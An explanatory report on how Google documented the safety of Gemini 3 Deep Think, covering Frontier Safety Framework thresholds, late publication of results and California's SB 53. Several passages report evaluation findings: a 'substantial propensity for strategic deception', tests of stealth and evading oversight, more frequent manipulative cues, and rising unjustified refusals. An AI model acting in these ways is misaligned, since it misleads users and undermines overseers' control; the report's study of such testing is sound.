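# Google's Safety Documentation for Gemini 3 Deep Think, December 2025 to February 2026

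## What Deep Think is and how Google documents a model's safety

Gemini 3 Deep Think is a reasoning mode for Gemini, Google's family of large language models. Paying users can turn it on for hard problems in mathematics, science and logic, though answers take longer. Google released it in December 2025 and upgraded it in February 2026. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, tests its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyber attacks, and publishes a summary of the results. The summary for the February upgrade appeared a week after the upgrade itself, in a document about another model, and critics objected. Whether their objection was justified depends on what kind of thing Deep Think is and what Google had promised to do when it changes.

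### What the mode does

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, ordinarily following one line of thought to the end. With Deep Think on, the model works through several hypotheses in parallel, writes Google product director Doshi (2025) in the announcement *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*. Li adds in *Google rolling out Gemini 3 Deep Think to AI Ultra* that the model reasons in repeated rounds and usually takes a few minutes to answer. Google doesn't say in its announcements how many lines of thought run in parallel or how the system chooses among them.

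Deep Think costs more because it produces more text. Models produce text in tokens (short pieces of words), each token takes computation, and Google charges developers by the token. Willison (2026), in *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, gives the price of the February base model as $12 per million output tokens for ordinary-length requests. In a hypothetical example with ten lines of reasoning of 20,000 tokens each, each line would cost 24 cents, for a total of $2.40. This extra cost is probably part of the reason Google limited the mode to Google AI Ultra, its $250-a-month subscription.

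Four dates fix the order of events:

- **18 November 2025.** Google released Gemini 3 Pro and held Deep Think back. The launch post, Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, gave the reason: "extra time for safety evaluations and input from safety testers".
- **4 December 2025.** Google opened Deep Think to AI Ultra subscribers.
- **12 February 2026.** Google upgraded Deep Think. In Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* post it also offered access through its API (the interface by which other software calls the model) for the first time, to selected researchers, engineers and enterprises.
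- **19 February 2026.** Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in preview and published its model card.

### A mode is not a model

Deep Think is a mode that changes how much computation a model spends on a question. It doesn't change the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to any input. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as "an optional setting" that takes effect "at time of inference", meaning when the model answers. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, treats it as separate from the three ordinary reasoning levels of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

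A mode keeps its name even when its underlying model changes. The December version of Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. A week after the February upgrade, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* announcement described the new model as the "upgraded core intelligence" that had made the upgrade possible. SiliconANGLE (2026) also reported that this core had debuted in Deep Think. Subscribers who selected Deep Think on 13 February therefore got a different base model from the one they had used a week earlier.

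Benchmark scores roughly show how much each kind of change matters. Switching the mode on raised Gemini 3 Pro from 37.5% to 41.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and from 91.9% to 93.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. Those gains came from inference compute alone. On ARC-AGI-2, which consists of unfamiliar logic puzzles, the December version of Deep Think scored 45.1% and the February version 84.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro without the mode scored 77.1%, which Google called more than double the result of Gemini 3 Pro, so the older model must have scored below 39%. Replacing the base model therefore added at least 38 points with or without Deep Think, while switching Deep Think on added 7.5 points to the newer model. The comparison is loose because the model could execute code in the December run, and Google did not say in its February post whether it could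 in the later one. Most of the February gain on this test seems to come from the new model, with only a little from the mode.

### Three kinds of document

Google publishes information about a model in three forms, and the dispute is hard to follow without keeping them apart.

A **model card** is a short document describing a model and its safety tests. The Gemini 3 Pro card is eight pages long and covers the model's design, training data, intended uses, benchmark scores, content-safety tests and severe-risk tests. Google says it may update a card later. As of November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page has an entry dated 1 August 2025 for the predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but none for Gemini 3 Deep Think.

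An **FSF report** is longer than the card and describes tests under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's own rules for testing models for severe risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) takes 25 pages to describe tests that the card summarizes in a single table. For example, the card reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges from an older set and none of 13 from a newer, more realistic one. The report adds that the model had 75 attempts at each challenge and that one success counted as a solution. It also explains that the model found an unintended shortcut on two of the eleven, which Google's experts examined and decided to count. A sceptic can use these details to challenge the result, which is hard to do from the card alone. The report also covers work by outside testers.

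A **benchmark methodology note** explains how Google obtained the scores in its announcements. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the note for the February version of Deep Think, is typical. For the International Math Olympiad, Google averaged four runs over the six problems and had independent experts check the answers. For the physics olympiad, it averaged eight runs and used Gemini as the judge, and outside specialists confirmed the gold-medal standard. The note contains no safety results, so it should not be counted as safety documentation.

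Google also published a technical report for the 2.5 generation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) compares this longer paper to an academic article. The relevant documents for Gemini 3 Deep Think are model cards and the FSF report.

### Critical capability levels

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), dated 22 September 2025, applied to both releases of Deep Think. Google wrote these rules for itself, and its own governance bodies decide whether a model meets them.

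The framework uses critical capability levels (CCLs), the levels at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets each CCL by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. For dangerous misuse, Google compares the model's help with what people could do without generative AI.

| Risk domain | What a model at the CCL can do |
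|---|---|
| CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at a severe scale |
| Cyber | Help with high-impact cyber attacks enough to add expected harm at a severe scale |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm at a severe scale |
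| Machine learning research and development | Acceleration: its use has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. Automation: it can fully replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | Understand its own situation and evade oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control; at a second level, even while Google monitors its relevant outputs |

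The harmful manipulation level was new in this version (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). The misalignment levels are illustrative, and Google attaches no formal criteria to them for accepting or refusing a risk.

If a model reaches no CCL, Google deems its severe risk acceptable and may release it. If a model reaches a misuse CCL, Google must develop safeguards and write a safety case, which is an assessable argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. An internal body must approve the safety case before any external release.

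### Alert thresholds and the safety buffer

Google does not run its full set of severe-risk tests on every model it trains. It therefore sets an alert threshold below each CCL to flag when a model may reach the CCL before the next risk assessment.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) explains the reasoning most clearly, under the name "safety buffer". If a frontier model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the CCL. This assumption holds if the gap between the alert threshold and the CCL is at least as large as the biggest gain in capability that could plausibly occur between two tests.

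This is a sensible way to save effort, but it depends on a good estimate of *g*. Google doesn't give a value for *g* or the length of the interval in the framework. It acknowledges that progress may exceed the buffer, in which case it may test more often or move the thresholds. For this reason, Google DeepMind says in the 3.1 Pro card that it tests when it detects a significant jump in capability, as well as "at a fixed cadence".

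The buffer gives less assurance than it seems to in two cases. One is cyber risk, where Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had already reached the alert threshold and Gemini 3 Pro was above it too. The inference depends on the earlier model being below *A*, so once a model is past *A*, only a direct test of the next model can show that it is below the CCL. The buffer therefore gave no assurance about cyber risk in either December or February.

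In the preceding generation, 2.5 Deep Think was the first model to reach the alert threshold for CBRN. Google DeepMind reports that it could not at first rule out that the model had reached the CCL. Further analysis found that it had not. Google later recalibrated the threshold to expected real-world harm, and Gemini 3 Pro fell below the new one. Still, the episode is a reason not to assume that a base model's results also cover the same model with extra reasoning at answer time. Version 3.0 of the framework partly addresses this by committing Google to test models with "appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations", so that the tests cover what people will later build with them. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. Version 3.1, from April 2026, adds "inference compute" to that list.

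### When a new version needs a new assessment

Under the FSF report of November 2025, Google conducts a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model. It conducts another for a later version if that version has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". This duty lasts until Google retires the model or deploys a more capable one.

The framework contains the same sentence about later versions, word for word. Google DeepMind explains there that a material change may alter the model's risk profile or mean that the earlier case for accepting its risks no longer holds. To find out whether a change is material, Google runs capability evaluations, for example when a training run ends. These include automated benchmarks in areas such as coding and reasoning.

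The rule joins its two conditions with "or", so a large enough rise in performance requires an assessment even without a new capability. But Google sets no figure for "material" and judges for itself what qualifies. A parenthesis in the framework also allows Google not to repeat steps where an earlier assessment "is still appropriate". The framework does not say what counts as a version, so Deep Think with a new base model could count as a later version of the old product or as the first external deployment of a new model. A new model must always be assessed, while for a later version the requirement depends on the size of the improvement.

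Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) later changed some of this. It turns the old reason for the rule into a second condition, so Google must also believe that the increase could materially undermine its case for accepting the risks. That makes a further assessment easier to avoid. In its glossary, two model versions count as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. By that definition, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google describes as based on Gemini 3 Pro, would probably be a later version of the same model. Version 3.1 also places the first assessment "prior to" external deployment, where version 3.0 has only "for". None of this was in force in February, but the changes show that Google thought the earlier wording needed work.

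Neither the FSF report nor the framework sets a deadline for publishing results. The framework's section on disclosure covers a model that has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Even then, Google only "aims" to share information with the appropriate government authorities, and it may consider telling other outside organisations. Version 3.1 keeps those terms. A company could therefore run every test before a launch, find no CCL reached, and publish the results a month later or not at all without breaking a rule in either document.

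## What Google published for the December 2025 release

Google opened Deep Think to subscribers on 4 December 2025, after holding it back for sixteen days, citing safety tests. Doshi's announcement included benchmark scores and instructions for switching the mode on, but no safety results. Android Central's *Gemini 3 Deep Think is Google's 'most advanced reasoning feature'* also mentioned the extra testing and noted that the app labelled the mode "experimental". Google reported the test results in two sentences in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, the base model.

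### Two sentences in another model's card

The card's eight pages contain only two sentences on the safety of Deep Think mode. One is in the section on content safety, which covers ordinary harmful output such as hate speech and harassment, and the other is below the table of severe-risk results. In both, Google DeepMind states that evaluations with Deep Think on gave results "consistent with the original Gemini 3 Pro assessment".

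Deep Think has no model card of its own, and it seems to have no separate Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) report either. As of July 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page, which offers the "full results" of its evaluations, had only one report, for Gemini 3 Pro.

It is unclear when Google wrote the two sentences. The card is dated November 2025, and Google DeepMind lists its last update as 18 November, the day Gemini 3 Pro came out. Google said that day that it was still testing Deep Think, so a finished result in that day's card would be strange. An early copy of the card also suggests that Google added the sentences later. *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the card had leaked early that morning, and BGR's *Gemini 3 Pro Benchmark Scores Leaked Before Launch* noted that the leaker had linked to a page on Google's own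 site. A third party saved the text that Google DeepMind had posted and then withdrawn. That copy has neither sentence and does not describe Deep Think as an optional setting. A copy from 10 March 2026 has both sentences and the description.

The leaked text doesn't settle when Google added the Deep Think sentences, because Google seems to have edited the card between the leak and the launch. In the leaked version the manipulation results "did not near" the alert threshold, while in the March copy they do "not reach" it. The table in the FSF report, which was online by 19 November, already had the March wording, so the launch version could have contained the Deep Think sentences too. But Google probably wouldn't call an assessment "original" on the day it first appeared, so it most likely added them around 4 December.

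The copies show only that the sentences were published between 18 November and 10 March. Google may have published its safety results for the December version on the day of release or as much as three months later. If it added the sentences after 18 November, it revised a safety document without changing the date, and people who had read the card at launch had little reason to look again.

### What the original assessment found

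Both sentences refer to tests of Gemini 3 Pro without Deep Think. In the content-safety tests, Google used automated scoring to compare the model with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score for policy violations improved by 10.4 percentage points on text prompts and got worse by 3.1 points on images. The score for unjustified refusals of borderline requests also got worse, by 3.7 points. Google's reviewers judged that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious.

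For severe risks, Google DeepMind ran what it calls its full suite of tests and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached no CCL. The CBRN tests combined multiple-choice questions, open questions and red-teaming, in which specialists try to extract dangerous help. The model's answers were generally accurate, but they added little to what is on the web and lacked the detail that actors with low to medium resources would need. They would mainly save such an actor time. Outside testers agreed with Google on chemical and biological risks. On radiological and nuclear risks, they rated the potential for misuse "moderate", the second of four steps, and found the answers too incomplete to help much. Google placed the model below the alert threshold.

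The result for cyber risk was closer, because Gemini 3 Pro met the alert threshold by solving 11 of the 12 older hard challenges, each of which tests a single bottleneck in an attack. The Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. Google's conclusion that Gemini 3 Pro was still below the CCL therefore depends on the model's failure at all 13 newer challenges, which simulate whole attacks with several stages. Google calls these results preliminary and does not report how far the model got in each challenge.

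To test manipulation, Google recruited 610 people online. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them and given manipulative techniques it could use, while 189 read flashcards with common arguments. Google measured their opinions before and after, and their willingness to donate money or sign a petition. The chatbots had more effect than the flashcards on most measures, but the difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro was not statistically significant. In a separate automated test, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, even when its only instruction was to help the user decide.

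The model stayed well below the alert threshold for machine learning research. In the exploratory misalignment tests, it solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges, and Google judged that it had reached neither level. Outside testers found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances. Google's experts accepted that this could affect users in rare cases, but thought severe harm was very unlikely because the model was so weak at stealth and situational awareness.

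### Criticism of the November documents

In *Gemini 3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) found the FSF report frustrating because Google withheld numbers that readers need to check its conclusions. His best example is the manipulation study. Google reports the effect as an odds ratio, 3.44 for one model and 3.57 for the other, without giving the baseline. An odds ratio of 3.5 means that 3.4% of the chatbot users changed their minds if 1% of the flashcard readers did, but 78% if 50% of the flashcard readers did. The first result would be reassuring and the second alarming, and readers can't tell from what Google published which is closer to the truth.

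He also objects that Google withheld the frequency of manipulative cues and the results of a laboratory trial of Gemini 2.5 Pro that it cites as evidence on CBRN risk. He suspects that the missing numbers look bad, but companies withhold figures for many reasons. In its August card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, for example, Google said it kept details of its CBRN threat models private to prevent misuse, though that reason hardly applies to the baseline of a persuasion study.

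His objection on cyber risk is stronger. After the model had solved nearly all of the old test, Google relied on a new one that outsiders cannot inspect. He believes Gemini 3 probably gives attackers substantial help and that Google plays this down.

Even so, thezvi does not think Gemini 3 has a frontier safety problem. He accepts the finding on machine learning research and gives Google credit for treating manipulation as a severe risk when other major laboratories do not. His main complaint about the severe-risk tests is that Google disclosed too little, and the two Deep Think sentences contain far less information than the report he was criticising.

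### What "consistent with" can mean

A reader can infer from the two sentences that Google ran some safety tests with Deep Think on and saw nothing that changed its conclusions, so the December version presumably reached no CCL. But "consistent" could mean that the scores were nearly the same or only that the conclusions were the same. If the model had solved all 12 hard cyber challenges with Deep Think on and got most of the way through several of the 13 newer ones, Google would still have concluded that it met the alert threshold but did not reach the CCL. Google could fairly call that consistent, although the model would have come closer to the CCL.

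The amount of inference compute can also affect test results. The cyber tests count a challenge as solved if one attempt succeeds, so a model that succeeds in 2% of attempts has a 78% chance of solving a challenge in the 75 attempts that Gemini 3 Pro had (1 − 0.98⁷⁵), but only a 64% chance in 50. With Deep Think, the computation allowed within each attempt matters as well. Google does not say how many attempts or how much computation per attempt it allowed in the tests with Deep Think on. It also does not say when it ran those tests or whether it ran the full suite.

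It also names no outside testers of the mode. In their section of the Gemini 3 launch post, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis and chief technology officer Koray Kavukcuoglu listed the UK AI Security Institute among the bodies with early access to the model, and Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode among its independent assessors. Google also promised in that post to get input from safety testers on Deep Think, but did not identify them in the card or the December announcement.

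The CBRN conclusion about Deep Think is also two steps removed from the full tests. Google DeepMind ran the full set on a "similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro. It applied the result to the final version because general capability tests showed no material change and limited extra testing gave no reason to repeat the full set. The sentence about Deep Think then extends the result to that mode. Each step may be sound, but Google published no measurements for the last one.

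Deep Think mode arguably could not have changed the cyber results much. The model had 75 attempts at each challenge, so it could already try many routes to a solution, which is part of what Deep Think does within a single answer. The score therefore probably reflects some of the mode's advantage already. The argument is weaker for CBRN, where experts judge the quality of individual answers.

### The card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

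Google had documented the previous Deep Think much more fully. On 1 August 2025, Google DeepMind published a separate 20-page model card for it. Google ran full severe-risk tests on that model because of "exceptional differences" between it and the versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google had already tested.

The CBRN alert was based largely on the judgement of eight internal and seven external experts, who worked through attack scenarios and estimated how much the model would help a person with few resources. They thought it helped substantially more than web searches with some stages. Google released the model before establishing that it had not reached the CCL, and added safeguards, including automated monitoring, human review of suspicious use and the ability to disable accounts. Google's internal safety council reviewed a safety case before launch.

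| Test | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro with Deep Think on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Alert threshold reached; CCL not ruled out at first | Below a recalibrated alert threshold | "Consistent" |
| Hard cyber challenges, older set | 4 of 12 | 11 of 12 | No score published |
| Newer end-to-end cyber challenges | No score published | 0 of 13 | No score published |
| Situational awareness | 3 of 11 | 3 of 11 | No score published |
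| Stealth | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | No score published |

The cyber scores are not strictly comparable, because Google gave Gemini 3 Pro more attempts and better tools. The CBRN verdicts are even harder to compare, because the threshold changed. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the new threshold, even though it did better on some multiple-choice biology tests than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which had reached the old one.

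The August card was incomplete as well. Outside testers had given Google only interim results on CBRN and cyber risk, and were still studying deceptive behaviour. Google disclosed that it had tested a preliminary implementation of Deep Think, with a slightly different prompt and serving setup from the one users received, but it gave no such information for the December version.

The CBRN alert is the best evidence that Deep Think should be tested separately, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached that threshold. But extra inference compute may not have been the cause, since Google had given Gemini 2.5 Deep Think additional training with new reinforcement learning techniques. Google had also added the in-depth expert exercise for this model, which may have revealed abilities that earlier, easier tests missed.

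The older Deep Think also improved more on its base model. It scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam against 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a gain of 13.2 points, while Deep Think added only 3.5 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score. The smaller gain could justify a shorter round of tests in December, although Google promised a "step-change" in reasoning in its launch post. It is a weaker reason for publishing no scores. Google had accepted that the mode needed separate testing when it held the mode back, and in August it had published detailed results even though the most important question was still open.

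## The February 2026 upgrade and the dispute over its missing safety results

Google announced the upgrade on 12 February 2026 with benchmark scores and a methodology note, but no safety results. For the December version, it had reported that test results with Deep Think on agreed with those of the base model, though it gave this only two sentences and may have published them late. Google published nothing equivalent for a week after the February announcement, although it had also replaced the base model.

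### The announcement and its scores

Google presented the new Deep Think as a tool for science and engineering. A mathematician at Rutgers University had used it to find a logical flaw in a paper that had passed peer review, and a laboratory at Duke University had used it to design a recipe for growing thin films larger than 100 micrometres. Most of the remaining evidence was benchmark scores. The scores in the table below come from The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think for complex science and engineering* and Google DeepMind's product page for the mode, *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*.

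| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Pro | Deep Think, February version |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (unfamiliar logic puzzles) | 31.1% | 84.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 37.5% | 48.4% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming), Elo rating | 2512 | 3455 |
| International Chemistry Olympiad 2025, theory | 69.6% | 82.8% |
| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter physics) | 39.5% | 50.5% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions that involve images) | 81.0% | 81.5% |

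Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 943 points above another should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−943/400)), or about 99.6%. The score on MMMU-Pro, by contrast, barely changed, and The Decoder inferred that the upgrade had mostly improved abstract reasoning. Programming and chemistry are relevant to two of Google's severe-risk domains, cyber and CBRN. Solving contest problems is very different from carrying out an attack or building a weapon, but anyone who saw these scores had good reason to ask what the severe-risk tests had found.

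Google explained its benchmark methods in some detail. According to Google DeepMind's methodology note, the ARC Prize Foundation verified the ARC-AGI-2 score, which comes from the semi-private set of puzzles that the foundation keeps off the public web. The Codeforces rating is based on one attempt at each of 222 problems of at least medium difficulty, from contests held between April and October 2025. Google also ran a version of Humanity's Last Exam with web search, blocking sites that might hold the answers. Neither the announcement nor the note includes a refusal rate, a severe-risk result, or the name of a safety tester or the base model.

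### A new base model under the old name

The upgraded Deep Think's base model was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind states on the product page that the mode is "built on top of Gemini 3.1 Pro" and labels its scores "Gemini 3.1 Deep Think Feb 2026". Those scores match the ones in the 12 February announcement, so the page describes the version Google released that day rather than a later rebuild. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, thezvi writes that the upgraded Deep Think "turns out to be a runtime configuration of Gemini 3.1 Pro".

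On 12 February, nobody outside Google could easily have known this. Google had not yet released Gemini 3.1 Pro or published a card for it, and the upgraded product was still called Gemini 3 Deep Think. thezvi at first took it for Gemini 3 Pro with better scaffolding. In that case, the Gemini 3 Pro card would at least have covered the underlying model. But the model was new, so for a week subscribers used a system for which Google had published no safety results, with or without Deep Think.

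### How much of the gain came from the mode

ARC-AGI-2 scores are available for both base models with Deep Think off and on. Google did not publish the gains in this table, which are differences between scores.

| | Deep Think off | Deep Think on | Gain from the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | 45.1% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 84.6% | 7.5 points |
| Gain from the new base model | 46.0 points | 39.5 points | |

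The score rose by 53.5 points from Gemini 3 Pro alone to the February version of Deep Think. The mode's share of that rise depends on whether one switches the mode on before or after changing the model. Averaging the two orders gives 42.75 points, about four fifths of the rise, to the new base model and 10.75 to the mode.

Percentage points may understate Deep Think's effect, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had less room left to improve. Deep Think removed 20% of the older model's failures and 33% of the newer model's. Switching to the new base model removed 67% of failures with Deep Think off and 72% with it on, so the switch also had a much larger effect when measured as a share of remaining failures.

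The runs also differed in their settings. Deep Think could execute code in the run behind the December score, as Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu noted in Pichai's launch post. VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro's "high" reasoning setting now behaved like a "mini version" of Deep Think, and that its new medium setting was similar to the old high one. If ARC Prize used the high setting to test Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, some of the 46 points came from extra inference compute rather than from the new model.

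ARC Prize's cost figures suggest that this effect was small. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever* puts Gemini 3 Pro at $0.81 per task, and the ARC Prize post that thezvi quotes puts Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.96. The newer model therefore scored about two and a half times as high for 19% more money. Unless the price of computation fell sharply in those three months, longer reasoning can't account for much of that gain.

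### The criticism and Google's reply

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, asked publicly whether he had missed the system card, another name for a model card. Given the jump in capability, he thought it would be "nuts" if Google had not made one. Companies that publish worrying test results are criticised for them, which he thought appropriate, but he worried that giving "a free pass" to companies that publish nothing would put more open companies at a disadvantage and encourage silence.

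This argument's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the February version being dangerous. It is weaker because Google published results seven days later. Still, publishing late gives a company some of the same benefit as not publishing at all, because the press and most users look at a new product on the day it comes out, and by 19 February Google was announcing something else.

thezvi took Calvin's side. He was glad that test results were coming, but he found both the delay and Google's claim that the testing "is not required" unacceptable. He wanted people to praise Anthropic and OpenAI for doing better, even where they had fallen short, and to criticise Google sharply for publishing nothing at release. The comparison with OpenAI is less flattering to OpenAI than it sounds. When Fortune (2025) reported an earlier complaint of this kind, that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without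 a model card, it added that OpenAI had published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks late.

Google's reply is known only through thezvi, who reports that Google made an initial statement and then corrected it. In the corrected version, Google said it did not consider that the increased capability triggered requirements under its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), but that it had run additional safety tests anyway and would share them shortly. thezvi paraphrases this without naming a spokesperson, so his exact wording is weak evidence of what Google said. He also doesn't say what the first statement was or what was wrong with it.

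If the account is right, Google did test the upgrade, and the dispute is about whether it had to and when it should have told people. The limited release gives Google some defense on the timing. Only AI Ultra subscribers and selected API users had access during that week, and Google DeepMind notes in the framework that small-scale, private deployments may carry much less risk than large or public ones. But anyone willing to pay could subscribe to AI Ultra, so the release was not really private. Google also did not explain, in its announcement or in the reply as thezvi reports it, why it could not publish a short table of safety results on the same day as the benchmark scores.

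### Brown's argument about inference compute

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics were missing the point. In a post that thezvi quotes, he argues that a model's intelligence now depends on inference compute. He says the difference between the low and extra-high settings of GPT-5.2 is already massive on the hardest tests, and that outsiders can write scaffolding that uses even more computation than Deep Think. He concludes that capabilities far beyond Deep Think's were already available to anyone willing to build such a system.

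Brown therefore blames the frameworks that AI companies use to manage severe risks. Companies wrote most of them around 2023, before extra inference compute helped much. He wants companies to ask how well a model could do if someone spent, say, $1,000 on a problem with a really good scaffold. If they tested every base model this way from the start, adding a mode such as Deep Think would probably make no meaningful difference to safety, apart from giving casual users a good scaffold. He later returned to this theme at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* proposes that evaluators replace single scores with curves that show performance at each level of computation.

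thezvi answered with a dilemma. If Google's scaffold was no better than what outsiders could already build, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with that kind of scaffold when it first released the model, and other companies should do the same with theirs. If the scaffold was appreciably better, it needed tests of its own. Either way, somebody owed the public a test at high inference compute.

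thezvi also disputed that a packaged mode adds so little. He argued that much of the work of using extra computation well is figuring out how. A person with $1,000 but no engineering skill can't get $1,000 worth of reasoning from a bare model, but can with a ready-made mode. thezvi thinks this matters because companies' safety cases rely largely on many imperfect barriers and on the difficulty of finding out how to do things. Brown had mentioned casual users as an exception, so they disagree mainly about how large that exception is.

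Both arguments compare the upgrade with Gemini 3 Pro, so they need revising once the base model is known to have changed. If Google had run Brown's $1,000 test on Gemini 3 Pro in November, the result would have been a good guide to what people could build on that model, but a poor one for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 at nearly the same cost per task as the older model's 31.1%. In Brown's terms, extra computation moves a model along its curve, while a new base model has a different curve that needs its own measurement.

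Brown's claim that outsiders could already do as well is also weaker than it was. Google did not offer Gemini 3.1 Pro separately until 19 February, so until then the public could not build scaffolding on it, though they could have used a rival's model. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and GPT-5.2 52.9%. With a large enough budget, either might have matched Deep Think, but Brown gives no measurement in the quoted post that shows this.

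His proposal still holds. Google needed to know what Gemini 3.1 Pro could do at high inference compute because it was about to sell the model that way, and Google itself added inference compute to the framework's wording in April. thezvi's dilemma is no longer needed to show that the upgrade required testing. He writes that the large jump in some benchmarks makes more sense now that he knows the base model was new, and a new base model calls for tests whether or not its scaffold is good.

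### Did the framework require a new assessment?

Whether version 3.0 of the framework required an assessment depends first on whether Gemini 3.1 Pro counts as a new model or a later version of Gemini 3 Pro. If it is a new model, the framework required one, because the upgrade was the model's first external deployment.

If the February upgrade is a later version, Google has to make the difficult argument that the increase in performance was not material. Between the December and February versions, Deep Think's score rose from 45.1% to 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and from 41.0% to 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. The scores rose most in reasoning and coding, which are among the areas Google DeepMind says it checks for such increases. Google's announcement also called the upgrade "major" and the Codeforces rating "staggering", which would make it awkward to tell critics that the change was immaterial.

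Google's best defence is probably that logic puzzles and programming contests are poor measures of severe risk. A model can improve a lot at both without becoming more useful to someone who wants to make a weapon. The framework also lets Google skip steps where an earlier assessment is still appropriate. But Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold for cyber risk, and a programming gain of this size is a reason to doubt that the old cyber result still held, which Google could only have checked by running new tests.

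In the card published on 19 February, Google DeepMind writes that it conducted "a full evaluation" of Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a focus on Deep Think mode, "following FSF protocols". This is also hard to reconcile with the reply. Perhaps Google would have run that evaluation on its regular schedule anyway. Or perhaps its reply meant only that the upgrade had reached no critical capability level (CCL), so the framework required no new safeguards. That would be much easier to defend, and a paraphrase could easily blur the difference between safeguards and tests. thezvi took Google to be talking about the tests.

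Google's framework probably required it to assess the upgrade, and Google says it did. The framework set no deadline for publishing the results, so the delay did not violate it.

### What California law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm ZwillGen notes, six weeks before the upgrade. If the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, the report must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The developer may put all this in a model card. The state's Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties.

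Catastrophic risk here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, by carrying out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. These cases overlap with the FSF domains, so Google's report would naturally draw on summaries of FSF results.

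Whether the duty applied on 12 February turns on three definitions in the text from the California Legislature:

- **Frontier model.** The developer must have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it. Google gives no such figure in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total along with the original training run. Since Google based Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro, the newer model must be over the line if the older one was.
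- **Deploy.** This means making the model available to a third party for use, but not mainly for developing or evaluating it. Google might argue that the API early-access programme, which it described as a chance to test Deep Think, falls under the exception. AI Ultra subscribers were paying for a finished product, so the exception would be hard to apply to them.
- **Substantially modified.** The law has no definition. Each large developer must instead explain in its own framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to require disclosure. The closest thing in version 3.0 of the FSF is the rule on new assessments, which concerns testing and not publication.

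The change of base model also leaves Google little room to argue that it deployed no new or modified frontier model. Google could have argued this with some confidence if the upgrade had only made Gemini 3 Pro think for longer, because computation at the time of answering does not count towards the 10²⁶ operations and does not change the model's parameters. But the upgrade runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Google would have to claim that the difference between the two models was not substantial, even though it had advertised the newer one as more than twice as good at reasoning on ARC-AGI-2.

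If Gemini 3.1 Pro is a frontier model under the law and the change from Gemini 3 Pro was substantial, the report was due by 12 February. The announcement and the methodology note did not summarize a risk assessment. Google published the model card a week later, which was on time for the separate release of Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February.

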